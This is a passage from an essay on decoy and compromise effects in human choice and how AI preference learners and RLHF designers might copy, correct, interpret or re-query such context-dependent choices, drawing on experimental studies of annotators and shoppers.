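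One commenter on the first post suggested looking for symmetries. If we agree that two situations are exactly alike, any systematic difference in our reactions to them is an error, and we pick one reaction to apply to both. The shelves with the two decoys could be such a pair. But agreeing that they are alike is also a human judgment, and it doesn't tell us which beer Dana should buy.

In one of Goetz's examples, a program refuses, as most people do, to push one person onto the tracks to save five from a runaway trolley. Goetz would call this encoding irrationality. In another reply, a commenter defended the refusal, arguing that people who believe a terrible act will serve the greater good are usually wrong. Goetz answered that this might settle the trolley case but not the general problem.

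A third commenter pointed out that most people get a well-known probability question about cancer tests wrong, and nobody wants computers to copy their mistake. Someone replied that morality may be more like chess, where most players at a tournament can say correctly how a knight moves because players like them keep the rules in force. Ranking B above its decoy resembles the probability question because anyone can check the answer, but choosing between A and B does not.

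Goetz's argument shows that the standard must come from people, but not that every choice meets it. Dana could supply the standard herself by saying whether she wants decoys to influence her. *Ethics is not geometry* also allows us to call a habit of mind a bias if it pushes in one direction across many domains. If decoys work the same way for beers, apartments and jobs, their effect fits that description. Goetz also sees a problem with treating all our present reactions as values, because doing so would make our present selves optimal by definition and rule out any attempt to improve.

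### Sugden's case for opportunity

Robert Sugden, one of the economists who criticised the idea of an inner rational agent, tries to avoid judging which choices are errors. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he describes the failures of standard choice theory as systemic and suggests that the best explanations of human decisions may not involve coherent preferences. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he instead judges an economy by the opportunities it gives people, whether or not their choices are consistent. Godden, reviewing Sugden's later book *The Community of Advantage*, explains that Sugden treats people as responsible agents, each of whom is better off with more opportunity than with less. On this view, if Dana wants A today and B tomorrow and is willing to pay for them, she should be able to buy both.

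In Sugden's 2004 model, rational traders compete to profit from the inconsistent choices of nonrational consumers, and the resulting economy still satisfies the criterion. Competition would also limit the money pump described earlier. If one shop charged Dana five cents for each swap, a rival could charge four, and the fee would tend to fall, though a shop without rivals could keep charging five.

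All this supports letting Dana choose, but it gives less support for a machine that chooses as she would. An assistant that ignored decoys at her request would respect her opportunities just as well, because making that request is one of the choices open to her. The criterion also makes it hard to count a decoy as a problem, since an extra beer on the shelf offers more opportunity. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction, but argues that it does not take psychology's insights seriously enough.

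### Forecasting and standing in for someone

Some systems need to reproduce context effects whether or not the effects reflect what people value. Suppose a consumer-protection agency uses simulated consumers to test whether a price list misleads shoppers. If the simulated consumers are immune to decoys, the agency will approve lists that mislead real people. It needs a model fitted to people's past choices, either a context-dependent choice model or perhaps multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), which models how attention moves between attributes such as price and quality.

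The case is less clear for a system that acts for someone. A person who sends a friend to the shop wants the friend to follow their tastes, but not to fall for a trick just because they would have fallen for it too. Copying does have one practical advantage, because Dana can predict what an assistant will buy if it shops as she does. If its designers have removed what they consider her biases, it may buy a beer she would not have chosen, and she may not be able to tell whether it corrected a mistake or overruled her taste.

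### Manipulation and the menu

The main objection to reproducing the effects is that an assistant that copies Dana's choices also copies her openness to manipulation. The assistant may even be easier to manipulate, because Dana visits a shop once a week, while a seller with access to the assistant could test thousands of shelves on it in an afternoon and keep the one that earned the most. The stakes can also be higher than the price of a beer. Harrison, Luchtenberg and Seiler (2023) wrote about using the decoy effect to improve the collection of defaulted mortgages, where a creditor may set the options that a person in financial trouble has to choose from.

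Supporters of reproduction can reply that we should regulate the menu and leave people's values alone. If a restaurant announced frog's legs that it did not have, we would blame the announcement and would not try to change the diner's desire for a good steak. Van Emmerick and Dold make a related argument about law in *Opportunity, not Welfare*. They want legal scholars to judge legal arrangements by the opportunities people have, as Sugden does, because people's preferences can differ from one arrangement to another.

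An assistant could also filter the options before choosing. It could delete every option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, then choose as Dana would from the rest. Both decoy shelves would shrink to A and B, and the shop would gain nothing by stocking decoys. This leaves Dana's way of choosing intact, but it assumes that the shelf with only two beers is the right one to choose from, which was also hard to justify in the case of correction. The filter also would not remove the $3.40 beer, which is higher in quality than the others. A broader filter could delete anything the person would never pick, but it would remove the frog's legs from the diner's menu, and the assistant would then choose fish for him.

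Regulating the shops has drawbacks as well. In the running example, 2% of customers buy the decoy, so a ban would remove an option that a few people want, which is a loss by Sugden's criterion. A regulator would also have to distinguish a decoy from a beer that merely sells badly, and the two can look identical on the shelf.

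## The view that learners should treat the effects as sensible inference

On a third view, people often learn from decoys and middle options, just as the diner who switches from fish to steak has learned something about the kitchen from seeing frog's legs on the menu. Dana doesn't know exactly what each beer is worth to her, and the other beers on the shelf help her estimate it. A learner should therefore work out both what she wanted and what she could infer from the other beers, and keep the two separate.

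### How a bad gamble can improve a guess

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) make this argument in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*. They use gambles, where average winnings give a clear standard for a good choice. For example, an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell included three gambles: a safe one with an 83% chance of $12, a risky one with a 67% chance of $15, and a decoy with a 78% chance of $10. The safe gamble beats the decoy on both chance and prize, while the risky gamble beats it only on prize. Multiplying chance by prize gives expected values of $9.96 for the safe gamble, $10.05 for the risky one and $7.80 for the decoy, so the first two are almost tied.

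Few people can do these multiplications accurately in their heads. Howes and colleagues give their chooser two imperfect sources of information. One is a calculation of each gamble's expected value, with random error added. The other is a set of comparisons on single attributes, such as "this prize is bigger than that one", which are sometimes wrong. The chooser then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both sources.

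A simplified case shows why comparisons help. Suppose the chooser knows only how the gambles rank on chance of winning and on prize, and that all chances from 0% to 100% and all prizes from $0 to $20 are equally likely. With two gambles, the better chance averages two-thirds and the worse one a third, while the better prize averages $13.33 and the worse one $6.67. Each gamble is better on one attribute and worse on the other, so each is worth an estimated $4.44. With three gambles, the chances average three-quarters, a half and a quarter, and the prizes average $15, $10 and $5.

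| Gamble | Estimate from ranks, two gambles | Estimate from ranks, three gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (83%, $12) | $4.44 | $7.50 |
| Risky (67%, $15) | $4.44 | $3.75 |
| Decoy (78%, $10) | – | $2.50 |

The safe gamble gains mainly because its prize is now the middle of three instead of the lower of two. The risky gamble loses because its chance of winning is now the lowest of three.

Suppose the rough calculations come out at $9 for the safe gamble and $11 for the risky one, and the chooser averages each calculation with the estimate from ranks. (An exact method would give more weight to the more reliable source.) With two gambles, the averages are $6.72 and $7.72, so the chooser takes the risky one. With the decoy present, the calculations stay the same but the averages become $8.25 and $7.38, so the chooser switches to the safe gamble.

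This reversal costs the chooser nine cents on average, since the risky gamble is worth slightly more. Howes and colleagues defend the policy by its winnings over many different menus. When gambles are drawn at random, one that beats another on both attributes tends to be a good one, and a chooser who ignored that would win less. A chooser who could multiply perfectly would gain nothing from the ranks and would show no decoy effect.

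### An agent that learns the effect by itself

That account fixes in advance which observations the chooser makes. In *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, Chen, Chang and Howes (2021) let an artificial agent choose its own. On each trial the agent faced three gambles and could calculate the value of any one, compare any two by chance of winning or by size of prize, or stop and choose. Each calculation or comparison carried a small penalty. Choosing the gamble with the highest expected value earned 1 point, and choosing any other lost 1 point. The agent trained on three million samples, none of which were human choices.

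The researchers compared this agent with one that could only calculate and another that could only compare. Without noise, all three came close to the best possible result. All three did worse as the researchers added noise to the observations, but the agent that could do both won more on average than either of the others at every noise level. So judging each option separately, as an ordinary reward model does, was the worse strategy whenever the judgments were uncertain.

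The agent with both tools also showed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects, all with one learned policy and one set of noise levels and costs. In a test based on Wedell's gambles, it favoured the target in the three conditions where people do. Like people, it favoured neither gamble in a fourth condition, where the decoy was in a neutral position. It chose the decoy about 2% of the time, as people did.

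People who show the attraction effect might be reasoning as the agent does, but these results don't establish it. Chen and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the noise and the costs until the agent's choices resembled human ones, and they used different settings for Wedell's gambles than for the test of all three effects. They say they aimed to show that the human pattern is among those the agent can produce. The agent's attraction effect ranged from zero to more than 43 percentage points depending on the settings, while the two human experiments they cite found 14 and 17.

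The direction of the changes is more informative, because the model could have predicted it wrongly. The agent's attraction effect grew when its calculations became noisier, and it shrank when its comparisons became noisier or when gathering information carried a larger penalty. Chen and colleagues connect this with experiments in which context effects weaken when people have to hurry. The model matches those experiments if hurrying makes comparisons less reliable or leads people to gather less information. If hurrying mainly makes people's calculations noisier, the model predicts a stronger effect instead. No experiment on people had tested the role of noise directly.

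The agent usually began by calculating all three values. On ordinary menus it then tended to choose, but on decoy menus, where two values were nearly tied, it went on to compare prizes. It used these comparisons to break the tie, and mostly took the gamble with the better chance of winning. If people work this way, decoys should matter mainly when the options are close, and following one will seldom make the choice much worse. However, eye-tracking research suggests that people spend more time switching between options than studying one at a time, so they may rely on comparisons from the start.

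### Menus as evidence about the market

Beers are harder to fit into this account than gambles because multiplying a beer's attributes doesn't give its correct value. Suppose Dana instead adds a score for quality and a score for cheapness, each estimated from ranks as before. The attraction effect remains, because beating the decoy on quality raises B's estimated quality score. But the compromise effect disappears, because a middle option's total of a half plus a half equals an extreme option's total of three-quarters plus a quarter. With gambles, multiplying favours the middle option because a half times a half is more than three-quarters times a quarter. Someone who thinks that choosing the middle beer is sensible needs another reason.

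Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, explains the effect as an inference from what the shop stocks. Many shoppers don't know how much quality they want in absolute terms, but they know how their tastes compare with other people's. Dana may not know whether a rating of 70 is worth $2.60 to her, but be fairly sure that she is about as fussy as the average beer drinker. If the shop stocks beers to suit its customers, the middle beer is probably meant for people like her. With only A and B on the shelf, she can't tell which one is meant for her. When the $3.40 beer appears, A becomes the middle one and she buys it, though neither her taste nor her rule for choosing has changed.

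In *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008), the economist Emir Kamenica examines whether shops would let such a rule keep working. In his model, some buyers are uninformed and firms know it. A buyer who knows her place in the range of tastes can find the right product if she sees everything that could be on sale. But each product has a fixed cost, so firms leave some out, and she learns less from a shorter menu. She then relies on what she believed beforehand, so her choices from short and long menus can conflict even though she reasons correctly about both.

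The same model covers choice overload, the finding that people sometimes buy less when there is more to choose from. Firms introduce the most popular varieties first. A buyer who has to pick blindly therefore does better on average from a short menu, where every option is popular. A long menu also includes niche varieties, so she may reasonably buy nothing.

Menus may also carry information about what other people care about. In three controlled experiments and one natural experiment, Bertini and Wathieu found that people would pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when the range was crowded. They suggest that shoppers who are unsure how much quality matters take a crowded range as a sign that others distinguish between similar products. On this explanation, adding beers between A and B could help A without making A or B a decoy's target or a compromise option.

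An experiment on hiring tested whether such beliefs are enough to change a preference. Participants set salaries for applicants to a job that used a special programming language. One applicant had written 10 programs in it, and the other had written 70 but had lower grades. People who saw both offered more to the one with 70 programs, while people who saw only one offered more, on average, to the one with 10. The participants also estimated how much experience a typical applicant has, and their answers depended heavily on whom they had seen. New participants then each set a salary for a single applicant, with one of those estimates as background information. Their salaries showed the same reversal, so the beliefs were enough to produce it.

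That reversal concerns seeing options together or apart, and involves no decoy. Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, applied a similar idea to the ordinary context-effect design. They asked people where the available products lay on a line from cheap and basic to expensive and good, then used the answers to calculate how far inference alone should shift choices. Inference accounted for about two-thirds of the average context effect and about half of the variation in the effect between product categories. If the same share held for the beers, roughly five of B's eight extra points would come from what shoppers learned, and the other three would need a different explanation.

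### Preferences built from past menus

Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, go further and drop the assumption that people know what anything is worth. Their chooser remembers only which options were available on past occasions and which of them were acceptable. When a new menu appears, the chooser recalls past occasions with similar menus and combines what it remembers about each option. The desirability R of an option x on menu o is

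R(x) = [sum over c of p(r | x, c) p(x | c) p(c | o)] / [sum over c of p(x | c) p(c | o)].

Here c is a type of past occasion, called a context. The term p(r | x, c) is how often x was acceptable in that context, p(x | c) is how often x was available in it, and p(c | o) is how strongly the present menu brings it to mind. R(x) is thus an average of past experience with x, in which the most relevant occasions count most.

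In their version of the frog's legs story, fish was acceptable 70% of the time in ordinary restaurants and steak was acceptable 30% of the time. In good restaurants the figures were reversed. If the diner thinks there is a 40% chance that this restaurant is ordinary, fish scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and steak scores 0.54. Steak scores higher whenever a good restaurant seems more likely than an ordinary one.

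The attraction effect works similarly. Suppose Dana remembers A and B each being acceptable 50% of the time when they were together, and B being acceptable 90% of the time beside its decoy. A shelf with all three beers reminds her of both situations. If she weights the two memories equally, B averages 70%. A stays at 50% because she has never seen it with only the decoy.

Srivastava and Schrater prove that such a chooser behaves as if it had one fixed ranking when three conditions hold. Its preference between any two options must be the same in every context, its preferences must not form cycles across contexts, and, for any two options, it must have seen the first without the second as often as the second without the first. Dana's experience fails the last condition because she has seen B without A but never A without B, and this imbalance makes her look inconsistent.

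The paper acknowledges a gap in the account. The effects come from background assumptions about what the chooser has experienced, and the formula only combines those assumptions. People in a laboratory have usually never seen the decoy before, so the explanation requires that seeing B beside a worse beer for a few seconds counts as a memory of choosing between them. The explanation also allows choices made for any reason to become preferences. If Dana once bought B because it was nearest the door, the formula treats that purchase like any other.

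### Recovering the goal

For a learner, all of these accounts suggest a change to the logit model. The learner could replace the fixed score r(x) with the person's own estimate of the option's worth:

P(x | S) is proportional to exp(E[u(x) | k, S]).

In this expression, u(x) is what option x is worth by the person's own goal, k is what the person knew beforehand, and E[u(x) | k, S] is the person's best estimate of that worth after seeing menu S. Adding a decoy changes the estimate but not u. Once the learner has worked out u, it can estimate the option's worth from its own knowledge and act on that estimate.

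With Wedell's gambles, an assistant that knows Dana wants the most money on average can calculate each gamble's expected value exactly. It chooses the risky gamble, which pays $10.05 on average, even though Dana would choose the safe one, which pays $9.96, from the same three. She would presumably approve once she saw the figures. The assistant does not have to decide which menu is neutral, because it judges her choices against what she would choose with full information.

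*Rational inference of relative preferences*, an earlier paper by Srivastava and Schrater, proposes a similar division of labour. Their model would first produce preferences that depend on what a person has had the chance to see. Inverse planning, which infers people's goals by assuming that they act sensibly, would then use those preferences to estimate the person's values, allowing for uneven exposure to the options.

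An assistant that knows everything relevant would make much the same purchases this way as it would by subtracting the decoy. When it knows less, the two methods lead to different choices. Suppose Dana's assistant is ordering dinner in a town where neither of them has eaten before. The frog's legs on the menu are evidence about the kitchen for the assistant as much as for her, so it should order the steak. If it has 500 reviews of the restaurant's cooking, the frog's legs add almost no information, and it can ignore them.

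The information an assistant needs also depends on which inference Dana is making. Exact prices and ratings can replace her rough impression of the beers, but they don't show how fussy she is. An assistant with a complete catalogue and no record of her taste is in the position of Wernerfelt's shopper, and the middle beer may be its best guess too. Chen and colleagues' agent did better by comparing options when its own calculations were noisy. An assistant with unreliable scores might therefore have good reason to show decoy effects, even without copying them from people.

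The method works best when the chooser is uncertain about a fact, such as the expected value of a gamble. Dana's choice between beers may not involve such a fact. The price and rating are printed on the shelf, and like SuperReasoner, she could know everything about both options and still not know which she prefers. In that case she can't learn anything about them from the decoy, and a learner that models her choice as an estimate will attribute a goal to her that she doesn't have.

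### When the menu misleads

A shopper's inferences from a menu are only as reliable as their beliefs about how it was made. In the simplified example, the ranks were informative because the gambles appeared at random. But experimenters and sellers build decoys by picking an option and adding a slightly worse copy of it. If the decoy was made this way, the safe gamble was certain to beat it, so the win is almost no evidence of how good the safe gamble is. A chooser who knew this would go back to an estimate of $4.44 for each gamble.

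Decoy experiments are therefore a poor test of whether people reason well in ordinary shops, since the participants may be applying a rule that works there. But this also means that Dana can reason sensibly and still be misled. In Kamenica's model, a firm may stock what he calls a premium loss leader, an expensive product of needlessly high quality that is unprofitable by itself but raises demand for the firm's other products. Huber and colleagues' $250 jacket would be an example. Buyers in the model understand the firm's incentives and allow for this, but real buyers may not, and those who underestimate the seller's influence will overpay.

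An assistant has an advantage here because it can check whether the 40-rated beer ever sells, whether other shops stock it, and whether it appeared in the week when B's profit margin went up. If the evidence suggests that the seller planted the beer as a decoy, the assistant should treat Dana's purchase of B as the result of a false belief and not count it in B's favor. This requires a model of the seller as well as of Dana. If the assistant assumed that all menus were honest, sellers could manipulate it as easily as a system that copied Dana's choices.

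The view also has to explain the repulsion effect, found in some experiments, in which a decoy makes people less likely to choose the option that beats it. Rahul Bhui and Yang Xiang argue in *A rational account of the repulsion effect* that this can be sensible too. If people think the same process produced the decoy and the option that beats it, a bad decoy suggests that the other option may also be bad. For example, if the 40-rated beer came from the same brewery as B, Dana might doubt the brewery and buy A.

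An account that allows a decoy to either help or hurt the option it resembles could explain any result after the fact. Bhui and Xiang reduce that risk by deriving how the strength of the repulsion effect should vary with the statistics of the problem, and they test those predictions in new experiments. A learner that watches Dana shop has less information. If she buys A when B's decoy is on the shelf, she may like A enough to resist the decoy, or she may have noticed that B and the decoy come from the same brewery and doubted B as a result. The first would be a reason to buy her A in future, and the second would be a reason to find out whether B is any good. To tell which explanation is right, the learner would have to know what she believed about the brewery.

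## The view that learners should ask again

If a learner cannot tell why Dana bought A from a shelf with B's decoy, it could ask her. On the fourth view, it should ask whenever her choice changes with the menu, because she may have no settled preference to copy or correct. It should ask a better question, give the choice less weight, or leave the decision to her.

### What a switch tells the learner

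Suppose Dana follows the model from the correcting view and buys B whenever v + δs, the value gap plus the decoy term, is above zero. She then switches only if v lies between −δ and δ. A learner can conclude from a switch that her preference between the beers is weaker than the pull of a decoy, but not which beer she prefers.

In an earlier example, B got 52% of the choices beside its own decoy and 34% beside A's. Suppose every shopper visits both shelves, the same 2% buy the decoys each time, and nobody switches away from an option when its decoy is present. Then 34% always buy B, 46% always buy A, and 18% switch. Correction gives every shopper the same slight preference for A. An assistant that asks again would buy B for those who always choose it and A for those who always choose A, and would only need to question the 18% who switch.

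It may not be worth questioning even them. If a decoy's pull is worth 15 cents to Dana, the wrong beer costs her at most 15 cents, and she might rather lose that than answer questions whenever she wants a drink. The case for asking is stronger when a person switches because the options are hard to compare. Someone choosing between two medical treatments may be unable to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. She may have no small, definite v for the learner to estimate, and much depends on her decision.

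### Four kinds of answer

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators, the people who judge a chatbot's replies, also answer without having an opinion when they supply data for RLHF. *Position* sorts annotators' answers into four kinds.

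| Kind of answer | What the person is doing | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having a view | Rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view from whatever stands out | Rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question |
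| Measurement artifact | Misreading the task | Rated a reply that only repeated the prompt 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, perhaps one still forming | Rated a reply that agreed with a political statement 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. The 44 cases are ones where a person gave the same reply to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart, so they don't show how common each kind is among ordinary ratings. The researchers sorted the cases themselves, partly by the prompt's topic. They assumed that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so they were likely to label a case involving one a "non-attitude".

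Ghafouri and colleagues propose four ways to test consistency, which are to repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare a person's answers on related items. They take an answer that changes on repetition as a sign of a non-attitude, and one that changes with rewording as a sign of a constructed preference. The tests don't detect differences in how people interpret a question if each person's interpretation stays the same. For example, one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both would pass.

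A designer could add a fifth test that changes the menu, showing A and B once with each decoy. Dana's switch would probably count as a constructed preference, since price and quality are both real considerations and the decoy affects which one stands out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers carry some information. They think that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a learner can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A.

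Repeating questions need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each annotator's items repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The repeats identify people whose answers are unstable but can't distinguish those with no view from those who form a new one each time.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators leave

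In PRISM, when the same person rated two near-identical pieces of material, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. However, only three of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs had the same meaning. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, so some difference was appropriate. For the three equivalent pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

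Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how much inconsistent annotators affect the final labels. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The half of the annotators with less variation within themes gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. When the researchers left out the other half, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

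This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the missing labels were noise. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives a low rating to a worried parent's question about self-harm and a high one to a request for instructions will look inconsistent on this measure, though they may be the more careful judge. The verdicts also came from simulated panels of five people, so they depend on who is on the panel. In the appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half could serve, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

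### Do people stand by choices that break IIA?

Armstrong's agreement test relies on what people in general would call a mistake, but researchers can also ask individuals about their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates, using six rules of rational choice. One was a version of IIA for a single person: if you choose an option from three, you should also choose it when one of the others is removed.

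Participants first decided whether to have each rule applied to their choices between gambles or to choose for themselves. For IIA, 83% chose the rule. Only 12% did so for a reversed version, under which removing an option should make you switch, so people weren't just accepting any rule. Participants then chose among real gambles that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Of those who had endorsed IIA, 38% broke it at least once.

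Finally, the participants saw each conflict on one screen. In the paper's illustration, someone chooses a 40% chance of $6 over a 20% chance of $10. When the menu also includes a 20% chance of $7, which is a decoy for the $10 gamble, they choose the $10 gamble. The person could change either choice, give up the rule, or change nothing.

Across all six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. This gives some support to both the correcting view and the view that learners should ask again. Many people regard these choices as mistakes once they see them together. But changing either choice restores consistency, so a learner would still need people's revised choices to tell which gamble they prefer.

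The result holds up better for IIA than for most of the other rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that only with IIA and transitivity (if you prefer x to y and y to z, you should prefer x to z) did people revise their choices more readily for the standard rule than for its reversed version. They repeated the IIA part online with 451 people and confirmed the main results, with smaller effects.

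Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online follow-up, which tested a different rule, gives a reason for caution. People who had accepted the rule changed 31% of their conflicting choices to fit it, and people who had accepted the reversed rule changed the same share to fit that one. Some people will apparently change their choices to fit whatever principle is in front of them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk (2026)* notes that experiments of this kind all involve some "education" or "preaching", whether researchers present a rule in the abstract first or confront people directly with their choices.

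### Asking with advice attached

An assistant that returns a decision to Dana will probably comment on it, and its comments become part of the context. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that studies decision-making, tested the effect of such advice on 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares four groups. The first had no AI help, and the second could click for advice from a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. The third had to send the chatbot a message before answering. The fourth also had to consult it, but the chatbot was told to encourage reflection and not to give answers.

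In the decoy question, people could buy an online magazine subscription for $59 or a print and online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription for $125. Without AI, this decoy reduced the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points. The share choosing the $125 bundle didn't rise, so most of the difference must have come from people choosing the decoy. That is not the usual attraction effect, and some of these people may have misread the options or preferred a simpler subscription.

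Among people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the decoy reduced the cheap option's share by about 30 points. BIT's own trials of the chatbot suggest why. When offered two options, it sometimes warned that the expensive bundle was there to distort people's judgment, which favoured the cheap option. When offered three, it correctly identified the decoy and explained that the decoy pushes people towards the bundle, but still recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. The chatbot's advice therefore depended on the menu more than the people's choices did.

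The reflective chatbot didn't help either. The drop in its group was about 17 points, and the difference from the group without AI was not significant at the 5% level. When everyone later answered a similar question about gym memberships without AI, the groups did not differ significantly.

These comparisons are uncertain because many people dropped out. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective one. BIT calculates that, under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out, some results could shrink substantially or reverse. Still, the comparisons give no reason to assume that prompting people to reflect will remove a decoy effect.

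### Reasons for choices people did not make

A learner might give Dana's choice more weight if she can explain it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether such explanations are reliable with a method called choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice and see whether the person notices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. Four times, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, told them it was their selection, and asked them to justify it.

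The 50 people noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of them missed all four of their swaps. One person had chosen a reply that explained why people associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The reply that replaced it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The other 91% of choices may still have meant something. In 34.5% of all the swaps, people didn't report a problem but gave a justification that matched the reply they had originally chosen, so they had evidently retained something about that choice. In 21% the justification matched the swapped reply, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. The page also showed only one reply at a time, so people had to notice the swap from memory of two short machine-written texts. They might notice more swaps if the choices were their own purchases.

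But the experiment counts against using explanations as a test. If an assistant tells Dana that she bought B and asks why, she may give a fluent reason even if she didn't prefer B or didn't buy it. The question may also change what she wants. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people chose between two faces, were given the one they had rejected, and accepted it as their choice. They tended to favour that face later. A better test is to have her choose again without telling her what she chose before, or to show her both purchases together, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with gambles.

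Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels reversed. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two replies were closest in score did far more damage than reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart. In one model, reversing the closest pairs changed the preferred reply in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the furthest. People are also most likely to be undecided about close pairs, so designers have good reason to repeat those questions. But the experiment exaggerates the harm from undecided people, because it reversed every label in the group, whereas undecided people would get many of them right by chance.

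### Teaching people how to answer

Designers can also change how people answer so that the answers fit the model the learner already uses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple delivery game. People learned how the game awards points and then compared pairs of short drives. A learner could assume that people prefer the drive that earned more points, or the one with better decisions. The two assumptions can predict different choices, since a vehicle may pick up a coin while heading away from its destination.

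The researchers tried to move people towards one of these standards by displaying the relevant number for each drive, teaching people to calculate it, or rewording the question. The first two methods had clear effects for both standards, although people who had learned to judge decisions did not apply the method to a new game. Rewording had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards counting points, in an experiment with nine people per group, and asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. Learners trained on the resulting answers usually played better, but in one experiment teaching people to count points made the learner play worse.

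Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is plausible for the game, because the researchers supplied the scoring and could check whether the learner recovered it, but nobody has given Dana a scoring system for beer. If trainers taught her that each rating point is worth five cents, A's 20 extra points would be worth $1.00, and she would pay the extra 80 cents for A at every shelf. If they taught her that a point is worth three cents, she would always buy B. Either way, decoys would no longer affect her and she would pass every test of consistency, but the preference would be the trainers'.

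Rewording a question is less worrying when the original was ambiguous. "Which beer would you enjoy more?" and "Which beer is better value?" are different questions, and Dana may have a settled answer to each. If so, a designer who asks the relevant one is measuring a preference she already had. The designer can check this by testing whether people's answers after training predict what they choose later, when nobody is telling them how to decide.

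### Evidence and authority

Whether designers may discount or overrule an answer depends on why they asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide the matter even if the designers disagree, as a representative group of citizens might.

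Suppose annotators judge which of two replies gives the correct dose of a medicine, and their verdict changes when a third reply appears. The correct dose doesn't depend on which replies are shown, so one of the verdicts is wrong. The designers should ask again or find an expert. They shouldn't assume the first verdict was right, because the third reply may have revealed an error the annotators had missed.

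If the question is how many people find a phrase offensive, the answers are evidence about a community. Coyne recommends keeping the proportions in this case rather than reducing them to a majority verdict. A proportion that changes with the menu of options may be a fact about that community, and designers should record it together with the menu that produced it.

The best reason to let a context-dependent label stand is that the annotator may have the authority to decide the question. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy, a question on which he thinks the public should have a binding say. A legislature may decide one way when choosing between two bills and another way when choosing among three, and both votes count. Coyne argues that it makes little sense to treat annotators as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing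 with one another. The filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested raises the same problem, because the annotators it removes are more permissive about harm. The filter improves the evidence if harmfulness is a fact that the remaining annotators detect better, but it takes votes away from one side if the annotators are there to decide what counts as harmful.

A vote has less authority if someone with a stake in the result chose the options. If a company added a third reply to steer its annotators towards the reply it preferred, it could not claim that the public had decided. The annotators should at least be able to vote again with the third reply removed.

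Dana has authority over her own shopping whether or not she represents anyone. If she sees her two purchases side by side and says she wants B from one shelf and A from the other, her assistant should buy them, even if it can find no reason for the difference. She may also leave both the rule and her choices unchanged, as people did in 37% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's conflicts. In that case, the assistant still wouldn't know which beer to buy after asking again.

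## How large and reliable the effects are in people

All four views assume that the other options on a menu often change what people choose. In the running example, a decoy adds eight percentage points to B's share of choices. If the usual effect is closer to one point, or appears only when people read prices and ratings from a table, many preference learners will have little to correct, copy or ask about.

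### The first experiments

Huber and colleagues tested 153 business students on cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. They compared how often students chose a target product with and without a decoy among the options. Students chose the target more often with the decoy in 18 of 24 comparisons. Its share of choices rose by about nine percentage points on average, ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. The gain was 13 points with range decoys, which are worse than the target on its weak attribute, but only 4 with frequency decoys, which are worse on its strong attribute. The 4-point gain could have been chance.

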